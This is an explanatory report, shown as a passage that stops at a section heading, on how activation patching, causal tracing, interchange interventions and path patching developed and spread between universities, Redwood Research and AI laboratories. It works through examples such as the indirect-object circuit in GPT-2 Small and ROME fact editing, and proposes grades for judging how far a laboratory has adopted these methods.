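# How activation patching and causal abstraction methods spread between universities, nonprofits and AI laboratories

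## What activation patching is and what would show that a laboratory adopted it

Activation patching is a technique for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and saves the intermediate values it computes. The researcher then runs it on a slightly different input, replaces one of its intermediate values with the saved one, and measures how much the answer changes. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by studying their internal computations.

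University researchers published early forms of activation patching for language models around 2020. Over the next three years, academics, the nonprofit Redwood Research and staff at the AI company Anthropic developed faster, finer and stricter variants. Laboratories, meaning the companies that train the most capable models (chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have adopted some of these methods more than others. Judging how much more requires knowing what a patch is and what would show that a laboratory had adopted a method.

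### The parts of a transformer

ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how likely that token is to come next. Its weights stay fixed after training, but it computes new internal values, called activations, for each input. A patch replaces one or more of these activations.

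Many patching experiments target the residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network at each token position. In GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers have used heavily as a test subject, this vector has 768 numbers. Two kinds of component add to it. Attention heads move information between positions: each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives each of them a weight, and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current position's vector. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) work on one position at a time and transform what is already there. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the update for a single layer, which comes to this if one ignores a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

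new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

The stream at any depth therefore equals the initial vector for the input token plus everything the layers so far have added. This makes patching convenient because a researcher can replace the term that one attention head contributed and leave the other heads in that layer unchanged. The later parts of the network then recompute from the altered sum.

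Components that work together on one behaviour form a circuit. Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the network's computation, with heads, MLPs or smaller units as nodes and the information passed between them as edges. A well-known circuit, which Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model in 2021, continues repeated text. Given the sequence A B C A B, one head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. At the final B, a head in the next layer uses that trace to locate the position of C and raises the score of C as the next token.

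### Information that a network holds but does not use

Before interventions became common, researchers often studied activations with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations to predict a property of the input, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. If the probe scores well, the activations contain information about the property. Belinkov argued in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that this result establishes a correlation but doesn't show whether the network uses the property in its own predictions.

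*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the gap with a tiny network that takes three numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. One hidden unit computes i + j, another computes i + j + k, and a third copies k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so only the unit that computes the full sum affects the output. A probe recovers i + j and k perfectly from the other two units, so someone relying on the probe results could wrongly conclude that the network computes i + j and then adds k.

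An intervention exposes the mistake. On the input 2, 3, 4, the hidden units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. On the input 1, 1, 4, they hold 2, 6 and 4. Copying the 2 over the 5 in the first run leaves the output at 9, but copying the 6 over the 9 lowers it to 6.

Another weakness of probes is that a flexible classifier can learn patterns of its own. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites an experiment where a probe scored 97.5% on real labels and 91.9% on a control task, a gap far too small to show what the network itself had learned. The paper also cites a standard from earlier work, that a good intervention changes a single intended factor, leaves the rest as intact as possible, and comes with a prediction of which way the behaviour should move. This standard is hard to meet in a network with many thousands of activations,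 and much of the skill in activation patching is in choosing two inputs that come close to meeting it.

### One patch, step by step

*Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) uses two prompts. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the natural next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the natural next word becomes "John". The paper measures behaviour by the logit difference, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John".

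*PatchLens* (2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, describes the experiment as needing two prompts and three forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. The numbers below are illustrative, though Nanda gives a real difference of about 3 for GPT-2 Small on this task.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is +3, which makes "Mary" about twenty times as probable as "John".
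2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3, and the odds are reversed.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, say the residual stream at one layer and one token position, with the value saved from the clean run. Let the remaining layers compute as usual. The logit difference is now +1.5, so "Mary" is about four and a half times as probable as "John", although the text still has Mary giving the bag away.

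To express the effect as a fraction, researchers divide the change that the patch caused by the whole distance between the two unpatched runs:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The patch has restored 75% of the clean behaviour. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the clean result. Barez and colleagues warn that the score can also exceed 1 or fall below 0, and that it becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted runs differ by very little. Scores in the middle of the scale can also mislead, because a patch that damaged the model's output so that both names scored the same would move the difference from −3 to 0 and count as 50% restored. In the example, only the part of the score above 50% shows the model favouring "Mary".

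A single patch tests only one place, so researchers repeat the third run over many places. The clean prompt has fourteen tokens and GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, so covering the residual stream takes 168 patches. Testing each of the twelve heads in every layer at each position would take 2,016. When Nanda swept the residual stream, patching the early layers had an effect only at the second mention of the giver's name, the one word that differs between the prompts. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer, without passing through the words in between. The sweep located the information but did not show what computation the model performs with it, a distinction Nanda is careful to make.

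The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. If both prompts are in English and both call for a name, the parts of the model that register those facts behave alike in the two runs, so a patch cannot reveal them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". A patch from an Italian version would show where the model represents the language of the text, while a patch from "The Louvre is in" would show where it processes the landmark.

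This control is the main advantage of patching over plain ablation, in which a researcher removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. Ablation disturbs everything the component carries. It also tends to push the model further than patching does into states it never reaches on ordinary text, so a drop in performance may reflect general damage.

### Two directions that can disagree

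The worked example copies clean values into a corrupted run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call denoising. This tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted values into a clean run, which tests whether the activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. For some arrangements of components, the two tests give opposite results.

Suppose a component C feeds the output and works only when A and B both carry the right value (an AND arrangement). In the corrupted run, both are wrong. Restoring only A or only B has no effect because the other is still wrong, so denoising finds only C. In the clean run, corrupting any one of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all.

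Now suppose that C needs only one of A and B (an OR arrangement). Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the behaviour back, so denoising finds every component. Corrupting just one in the clean run has no effect, because the other is still enough for C. A researcher who relied on noising would report that neither A nor B matters.

Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented example of the AND case. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using an attention head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together. With random words as the corrupted prompt, noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word representations, while denoising identifies only the neuron. The neuron's clean value was computed from clean inputs, so restoring that value alone restores the answer. OR arrangements occur in real models as backup heads, which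 take over part of a task when a researcher disables the head that normally performs it.

A published claim that an attention head "matters" is hard to interpret without knowing the direction of the patch. For the same reason, two laboratories could both report using activation patching but have tested quite different things.

### Several names for overlapping procedures

The method is hard to trace by name because it has several. A footnote in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists three alternatives to "activation patching" with their sources: causal mediation analysis (Vig and colleagues, 2020), interchange interventions (Geiger and colleagues, 2020 and 2021) and causal tracing (Meng and colleagues, 2022). A fourth is resampling ablation, a term from Redwood Research's 2022 work.

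The terms come from separate groups with different purposes, and their meanings only partly overlap. Causal mediation analysis is a general statistical method for splitting an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that does not, and patching is one way to measure that split. An interchange intervention performs the same swap as a patch, but the researcher compares the result with the prediction of a simpler causal model that the network may or may not implement. Causal tracing, in its original form, uses only one prompt, adding random noise to the input and then restoring clean activations one at a time. Resampling ablation, another name for noising, replaces an activation with its value on another input to break a behaviour.

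Attempts to standardize the terminology disagree. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, but note that some authors extend "activation patching" to ablation and others to any change to an activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses it as a collective term that includes replacing activations with zeros, averages or noise. Nanda's 2023 post introduces activation patching as "aka causal tracing" but later reserves "causal tracing" for patches from clean to corrupted. In 2024, he and Heimersheim advised against using "causal tracing" at all. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still gives "causal tracing" and "interchange interventions" as synonyms for activation patching.

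Counting method names in laboratory papers is an unreliable way to measure adoption, because it misses some uses and overcounts others. A search for "activation patching" misses teams that ran the same experiment under the name "interchange intervention". A search for all the names at once picks up plain ablations, which are older and can be run by researchers who don't know this literature. It can also count one piece of work several times. *The Hydra Effect*, a Google DeepMind paper by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), credits causal tracing to Meng and colleagues and resample ablation to Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, so a tally by name would list it under two methods. The meaning of "path patching" also varies, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) redescribes one well-known use of it as "edge resample ablation". A sounder test of adoption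 is to check which activation the researchers replaced, where the new value came from and what output they measured.

### Four grades of adoption

The literature gives little guidance on judging how far a laboratory has adopted a method. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) argues that the field has no standardised process for recording, comparing and auditing patching practices across studies. The four grades below are a working convention and apply separately to each method and each laboratory.

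| Grade | Evidence that shows it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | A laboratory's paper refers to the work that introduced the method | Whether anyone at the laboratory ran it |
| Tried once | Laboratory staff publish one experiment that performs the procedure | Whether they ever used it again |
| Used routinely in research | Several laboratory papers, over a year or more and from more than one set of authors, apply the method as an ordinary step | Whether it has any bearing on the models that the company sells |
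| Used in work on released models | A safety report, audit or similar document gives results of the method on a model that the company offers to the public | Whether the results changed any decision |

If a university student patches GPT-2 Small during an internship, with academic co-authors, the paper shows that the laboratory hosted work using the method. This is weaker evidence of adoption than a staff team patching the company's own large model. Work on GPT-2 also does not qualify for the highest grade, which requires a model that the laboratory is preparing for public use or already offers. OpenAI did release GPT-2, but researchers use it because it is convenient to study. General statements about the field do not count towards a laboratory's grade either. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) calls causal tracing and activation patching standard tools for locating the activations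 behind a behaviour. That may well be true of published research, but it is not evidence of practice inside a particular company.

The most serious limit is that outsiders cannot see unpublished work. Attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, began as a project that Nanda worked on at Anthropic but didn't finish. He credits much of it to four members of the team there, and later wrote a post about it in his own time and in a personal capacity. Without that post, there would be no public account of the project. The grades therefore show the minimum that a laboratory has done. If nothing has been published about a laboratory's use of these methods, outsiders can conclude only that there is no public evidence of use. A laboratory that publishes freely will also tend to look like a heavier user than a secretive one, even if both work in the same way.

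## Causal mediation analysis and interchange interventions in academic research, 2020–2022

Two university groups brought activation patching into language-model research in 2020. A team based mainly at Harvard used it to measure how much of a model's gender bias passes through each of its components, and a group at Stanford used it to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. In 2022, a third team used a variant of the method to look for where a model stores facts.

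### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect is direct and how much passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. In 2001, the computer scientist Judea Pearl illustrated this with a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin. The aspirin has its own effect on the disease, so the drug influences recovery both directly and through the aspirin.

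Pearl separated the drug's direct effect on recovery from its effect through aspirin use by considering two hypothetical cases. The natural direct effect is the change in recovery if patients take the drug but use only as much aspirin as they would have used without it. The natural indirect effect is the change if patients skip the drug but use as much aspirin as they would have used with it. In an invented example, 40% of patients recover without the drug and 70% with it. With the drug but no extra aspirin, 60% recover, and with only the extra aspirin, 50% do. The total effect is 30 percentage points, of which 20 are direct and 10 indirect.

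The direct and indirect effects do not have to add up to the total effect. If the extra aspirin helped only patients who were also taking the drug, the indirect effect would be zero and the direct effect would still be 20 points. The remaining 10 points would come from combining the drug with the extra aspirin.

In medicine these quantities are hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without aspirin. Statisticians have to compare different patients and assume that no hidden factor influences both aspirin use and recovery. But a researcher studying a neural network can run the network on both inputs and set the mediator to any value.

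### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated the parts of a language model as mediators in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), which studied several sizes of GPT-2. They worked at Harvard, Tel Aviv University and Salesforce Research, and Vig did his part of the work while at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC).

Their measure of bias is the probability of the continuation that goes against a stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 0.03 and "she" about 0.22, so the ratio is 0.14. A value of 1 would mean no preference. When the researchers replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. Writing y for the ratio, they defined three effects for each example:

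total effect = y("man") / y("nurse") − 1

direct effect = y("man", with the component held at its "nurse" value) / y("nurse") − 1

indirect effect = y("nurse", with the component set to its "man" value) / y("nurse") − 1

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The team averaged each effect over many examples to get a figure for the whole model.

The indirect effect comes from an activation patch in which the model processes "nurse" while one component holds the value it computed for "man". The direct effect uses the opposite patch, in which the model processes "man" while the component keeps its value for "nurse". Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the part of the change that disappears when the component keeps its old value. In GPT-2, the direct and indirect effects of the leading attention heads added up to roughly the total, which Vig and colleagues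 found surprising in a nonlinear model. Patching those heads in either direction would therefore have given about the same result.

The experiments on neurons used 17 sentence templates and 169 occupations, which gave 2,873 prompts. A "neuron" here is a single number in the vector at the position of the occupation word. For attention heads, the team used sentences from two existing tests of gender bias, Winobias (160 and 130 examples from its two parts) and Winogender (44). One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and the possible continuations are "was caring" (if "she" is the nurse) and "was screaming" (if "she" is the farmer). The intervention changed "she" to "he", and the patch replaced a head's attention weights.

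On Winobias, the total effect was 0.249 in GPT-2 Small and 1.049 in the largest version, against 0.066 in a small model with random weights. Training had therefore produced most of the bias, and the larger model was more biased. Total effects on the occupation prompts were far larger, at about 112 for GPT-2 Small and 225 for the largest model, but they did not rise steadily across the sizes in between. These figures can't be compared with the Winobias ones because the total effect is a ratio, which grows very quickly when its starting value is small.

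Patching 10 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads matched the effect of patching all 144. The team chose the 10 greedily, adding at each step the head that increased the effect most, and the first six came from layers 4 and 5. One of the heads attended to the person who fitted the stereotype, another to the words after that person, and a third to the other person in the sentence. The other 134 heads may also have influenced the answer, because heads that push it in opposite directions can cancel out when researchers patch them all together.

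Changing about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of changing all of them, and most of these were in the word embeddings and the first layer. The small share of neurons needed is a more useful result than their location. The two prompts differ only in the occupation word, and the patched values are at that word's position, so replacing the whole embedding there is the same as replacing the word.

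NeurIPS accepted the paper, but its reviewers criticised the binary treatment of gender, the simple test sentences and the amount of computation needed to test every component of a large model. One reviewer also objected that the paper did not state the assumptions of mediation analysis, such as the absence of hidden common causes, and suggested that a transformer's residual connections might violate them. This objection is weaker for a network than for a medical trial because, as *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* pointed out the next year, a network is a closed system in which researchers can observe and control everything. The reviewer raised the paper's score after reading the response to the reviews.

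As a next step, Vig and colleagues suggested measuring effects along specific paths through the model, which researchers later did with path patching.

### Interchange interventions at Stanford

The Stanford group began with a hypothesis about the whole computation. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), Geiger, Richardson and Potts studied how BERT, a Google language model, judges whether one sentence follows from another. They already cited Vig and colleagues. Richardson was at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

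Geiger and his co-authors tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differed in one word. "Dance" implies "move", but negation reverses the implication, so "not move" implies "not dance". A short algorithm can decide whether one sentence implies the other by finding the relation between the two words and reversing it if the sentences contain "not". If BERT uses this algorithm, some vector inside it should hold the word relation. Swapping that vector between two examples should leave the answer unchanged when their word relations match and reverse it when they differ. Geiger's team named this swap an interchange intervention.

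The researchers narrowed the search to 36 locations and chose the most promising one. There they swapped vectors between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. BERT's behaviour matched the algorithm for every swap within four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. If swaps had a random effect on the output, the expected number of matching groups with more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth. The largest group is less than 4% of the data, but the researchers fully tested only one location and used a quick search that could have missed larger groups. They said the method did not yet have a formal grounding.

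*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* supplied the grounding for interchange interventions in 2021. Its main example is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y, stores the result at some location, and then adds z. The test uses a base input of 1, 2, 3 and a source input of 4, 5, 6.

1. On the base input, the hypothesised algorithm computes 1 + 2 = 3 and then 3 + 3 = 6.
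2. On the source input, it computes 4 + 5 = 9 and then 9 + 6 = 15.
3. Putting the source value of x + y into the base calculation gives 9 + 3 = 12.
4. The researcher makes the same swap in the network, copying the vector at the chosen location from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network also outputs 12.

An output of 6 would mean that the location has no influence on the answer, and 15 would suggest that it already holds the full sum. An output of 12 supports the hypothesis that the location holds x + y, but the swap would also give 12 if the location held x + z, since 4 + 6 + 2 = 12. Changing the source input to 4, 5, 9 distinguishes the two explanations, because the output would still be 12 if the location held x + y but would be 15 if it held x + z. The formal test therefore requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every pair of inputs.

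Real networks rarely pass such a strict test. For a BERT model trained on a harder inference task, the Stanford group searched 1,000 examples for the largest subset in which every swap worked in both directions. Almost every step of their proposed algorithm had a subset of significant size, and the subsets were much smaller for an older type of network that had failed to learn the task. Probes trained on the same vectors recovered the relation between two noun phrases from nearly every location, but swaps showed that the model used this relation to produce the answer at only a few of them.

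A simpler score followed in December 2021. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, defined interchange intervention accuracy as the share of base–source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same output after matching swaps:

accuracy = pairs on which the two outputs agree / all pairs

They illustrated it with a tiny network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true. Two hidden units each depend mostly on one input, and the output is "true" if their values add up to more than 1. The network answers correctly on all four combinations of inputs. The table shows one swap that exposes a problem.

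| Run | First unit | Second unit | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| Source: true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| Base with first unit from source | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.00 | False |

The first input is true in both runs, so if the first unit stored only that input, the swap would change nothing. The output changes because the unit also responds slightly to the second input. Across both units, 6 of the 32 possible swaps produce the wrong output, for an accuracy of 81.25%. The paper's main proposal was to train networks to pass these tests, and in this example one training step raised the accuracy to 100%.

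A network that output "false" after every swap would score 75% on this task, because the algorithm itself gives "true" after only a quarter of them. The earlier Stanford paper had reduced this problem by reporting success rates only for swaps that should change the answer. The score also penalises the network for its behaviour in a state it never reaches by itself, since no real input gives the two units the values 0.45 and 0.55 together. That penalty is fair if an explanation has to predict what would happen under any intervention, but harsh if it only has to cover ordinary use.

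All these tests assume that the researcher can list the locations where a variable might be. Geiger and colleagues later developed a general theory of causal abstraction and a way to learn where a variable is, even when it is spread over many neurons.

### Causal tracing and the storage of facts

The best-known patching experiment of the period was designed to find where GPT-2 stores facts. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which reported the experiment, built directly on Vig's work and shared an author with it, Yonatan Belinkov. The other authors were at MIT and Northeastern University.

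Their method, causal tracing, starts with a prompt the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the model predicts "Seattle". The researchers then corrupt the run by adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which is usually enough to make the model stop predicting "Seattle". The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. Finally, they restore one activation to its value from the clean run and measure how much the probability of "Seattle" rises. This rise is called the indirect effect.

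The team applied this to 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. Activations near the end of the prompt also mattered, as expected just before the model answers, but the strong effect in the middle layers at the subject's name was new.

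Restoring only the MLP outputs at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues then restored the vector at a low layer but froze the later MLP outputs at their noisy values, and most of the benefit disappeared. The clean vector had evidently helped by giving those MLPs the right input. The researchers concluded that the middle MLP layers identify a subject and retrieve facts about it, and that attention then moves the facts to the end of the prompt.

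To test this, they changed a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats a weight matrix W as a memory that returns a value vector v when it receives a key vector k. The key is the layer's average internal activation at the end of the subject's name, taken over several short texts. The researchers find the value by optimisation, searching for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. They then add a correction to W:

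new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, so the layer now returns the new fact for that subject. The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, summarizes which keys the layer usually receives, and using it ensures that the edit changes other memories only slightly.

On a test set of false statements, ROME made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer for 100% of the original prompts and 96.4% of reworded ones. The model still gave the right answer for similar subjects 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning also reached 100% on the original prompts but cut the score for similar subjects to 40.4%. When ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model still gave physics as Robert Millikan's field. On average, edits at the 18th layer carried over best to reworded prompts. This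 layer was close to where tracing had found the strongest effect, which the team took as support for its account of how the model stores facts.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked the connection between tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, could reproduce. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers where that fact has a strong tracing effect.

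Facts with stronger tracing effects at a layer were not easier to edit there. At layer 6, the layer ROME uses by default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME and its successor MEMIT make their edits in layers 4 to 9, and these edits worked even for the many facts whose strongest tracing effects were in other layers.

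The result held when the team used other measures of success, other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. These checks were important because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little variation to explain. The team also changed the task to resemble tracing more closely, for instance by erasing a fact or forcing the model to give the right answer to a noisy prompt. Even in the most favourable case, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

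The two papers conflict less than this suggests. Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts, and on average the middle layers did well in both tracing and editing. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well, in which case tracing would not need to identify a single best layer to edit. Hase and colleagues went further, suggesting that many layers could store a fact and that an edit at one layer can override information added at others. They still considered tracing useful for studying where a model carries factual information as it processes a prompt, and they thanked Meng and Bau for discussing the methods and conclusions with them.

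Their result undermines a common way of checking such findings, because a successful edit at a location identified by tracing is weak evidence if edits elsewhere would have worked as well. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) also challenged the claim that ROME edits facts. It found that many individual traces lacked the reported pattern and that edits did much worse on tests of symmetry and synonymy than on the edited statement itself. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem, noting that a model stores "The Space Needle is in Seattle" separately from the reversed statement, so changing both takes two edits.

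Academic researchers continued to use the editing method despite these doubts. For example, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that isn't a transformer.

### What the laboratories were using

Anthropic's interpretability research in these years followed a different tradition. In December 2021, the company published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues). In a summary reproduced in the forum post *transformer circuits*, the team said it aimed to reverse engineer language models into programs that people can understand. It named as its inspiration the Distill Circuits thread, a series of articles on image-recognition networks that Chris Olah and colleagues had begun at OpenAI in 2020.

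This approach relied heavily on reading weights. By multiplying an attention head's weight matrices together, the researchers could work out which tokens it would tend to attend to and which it would make more likely, without choosing a pair of prompts. However, they could do this cleanly only in very small models, while causal tracing worked on GPT-2 XL. Anthropic's 2022 papers on its Transformer Circuits Thread include one on toy models of neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, one on a new activation function and one on induction heads, which continue repeated text. The induction-head study also used ablation, removing heads from small models to see how much worse the models became at learning from their prompts.

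Ideas passed between the two traditions. Meng and colleagues cited Anthropic's 2021 paper for its finding that attention copies information between positions, which fitted their own account of how facts reach the end of a prompt. Nanda's attribution patching project at Anthropic remained unpublished until 2023. Technology companies had begun funding the university research earlier. Two of Vig's co-authors had research awards from Google and Facebook, and both companies helped to fund the Stanford group's 2021 paper. These grants show that the companies were interested in the field, but not that they used the methods themselves.

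Google's first use of causal tracing in the public record reviewed here is the paper by Hase and colleagues. Hase, from the University of North Carolina, did the work as a student researcher at Google, and two of his three co-authors, Been Kim and Asma Ghandeharioun, worked at Google Research. They ran the method themselves and credited it to Meng and colleagues. Because this was a single, student-led study of a model from outside Google, Google's use of causal tracing rates no higher than "tried once" at the start of 2023.

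## Path patching, from Redwood Research to automated circuit search, 2022–2023

Patching a whole attention head shows how much the head matters to an answer, but not which later parts of the model use its output. Every later head and MLP reads from the residual stream, so a change to the head's output reaches all of them, and the measured effect combines the effects along every route. In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research devised a way to change one route at a time, which they named path patching.

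In an invented network, component A writes a number a, B reads it and writes 2a, C reads it and writes 3a, and the output is the sum of all three. On the clean input, a is 1 and the output is 6. On the corrupted input, a is 0. Activation patching replaces A's value with the corrupted one everywhere, which lowers the output to 0 but shows only that the whole output depends on A. Path patching can send the corrupted value to one component at a time. The output falls to 4 (1 + 0 + 3) if only B receives it and to 3 (1 + 2 + 0) if only C does, so the connection from A to C affects the output more than the one from A to B.

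### The path patching algorithm

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues use four forward passes to test the connection between an attention head (the sender) and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the final residual stream, from which the model computes its scores. It can also be one of three inputs to a later head: the query (what the current position is looking for), the keys (what the earlier positions offer for matching) or the values (what the head copies from the positions it attends to).

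1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again with the sender's corrupted output in place. Hold every other head at its clean output, let the MLPs recompute, and record the input that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the clean prompt a last time, with the sender back to normal. Give the receiver the recorded input, let everything after it respond as usual, and measure the change in the logit difference.

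Holding the other heads fixed in step 3 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through another head. The MLPs can still change, so a connection counted as direct may pass through one or more of them. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The method is a form of noising, so it can miss a head that has a backup.

### The indirect-object circuit

The team used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI. The team generated sentences from 15 templates, and GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the corrupted prompts, the team replaced the names with three unrelated ones, which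 left no single right answer.

The team searched backwards from the output. Using path patching with the final residual stream as the receiver, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that favoured the right name, and called them name movers. On average, these heads gave the right name 59% of their attention. The team also checked whether the heads copy names in general, by computing what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with under 20% for an average head.

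The next receivers were the name movers' queries, which determine where those heads look. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 had a strong effect there. When the researchers patched all four connections together, the name movers paid more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so the normal job of the four heads is to steer attention away from the repeated name. Two more rounds led to heads that detect the repetition and to heads that supply them with information. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. (The abstract on the ICLR conference's page for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives 28.)

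| Type of head | Number | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that information to locate the first |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
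| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over much of the work if the name movers are missing |

The S-inhibition heads, named after the subject of the sentence, could be passing on either the name to avoid or its position. To separate the two, the team patched in these heads' outputs from sentences that reversed one signal and preserved the other. Reversing the position signal moved the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77. Reversing both moved it to −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary". The heads mostly pass on the position, and the name plays a smaller part. The team used ordinary activation patching for this experiment because they wanted to know what the heads' output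 contained, not where it went.

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over their function. They suspected that this redundancy came from GPT-2's training with dropout, which encourages redundancy by switching off random parts of the network, but they did not test this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

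To check the circuit, the team replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on the three-name sentences. They then applied three criteria, in which F stands for the average logit difference, M for the whole model, C for the circuit and K for a set of heads to remove.

| Criterion | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: the circuit performs like the model | F(M) − F(C), in absolute value | 0.46, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference |
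| Completeness: the two still match after losing the same heads | F(C without K) − F(M without K), in absolute value | Small for random sets and whole head types, up to 3.09 for the worst sets found |
| Minimality: every head contributes | Change in F from removing one head, after removing a suitable K | At least 1% of the original logit difference for each head |

The completeness result is the weakest of the three. The worst sets came from a search that added heads one at a time to maximize the mismatch. A mismatch of 3.09 is nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the 26 heads do not capture. The sets mixed heads of several types, and the team could not explain most of them.

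Judged by faithfulness alone, a simpler circuit with 13 heads would have looked better, because it came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. But it was a worse explanation. It left out the backup and negative name movers and the less clear-cut detectors, and it failed the completeness test even on random sets of heads. The 87% figure also depends on the MLPs, which the researchers left intact throughout. Removing any one MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the model's ability to do the task, and the circuit does not explain what they do.

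Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model rated the wrong name more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

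### Testing a whole set of paths

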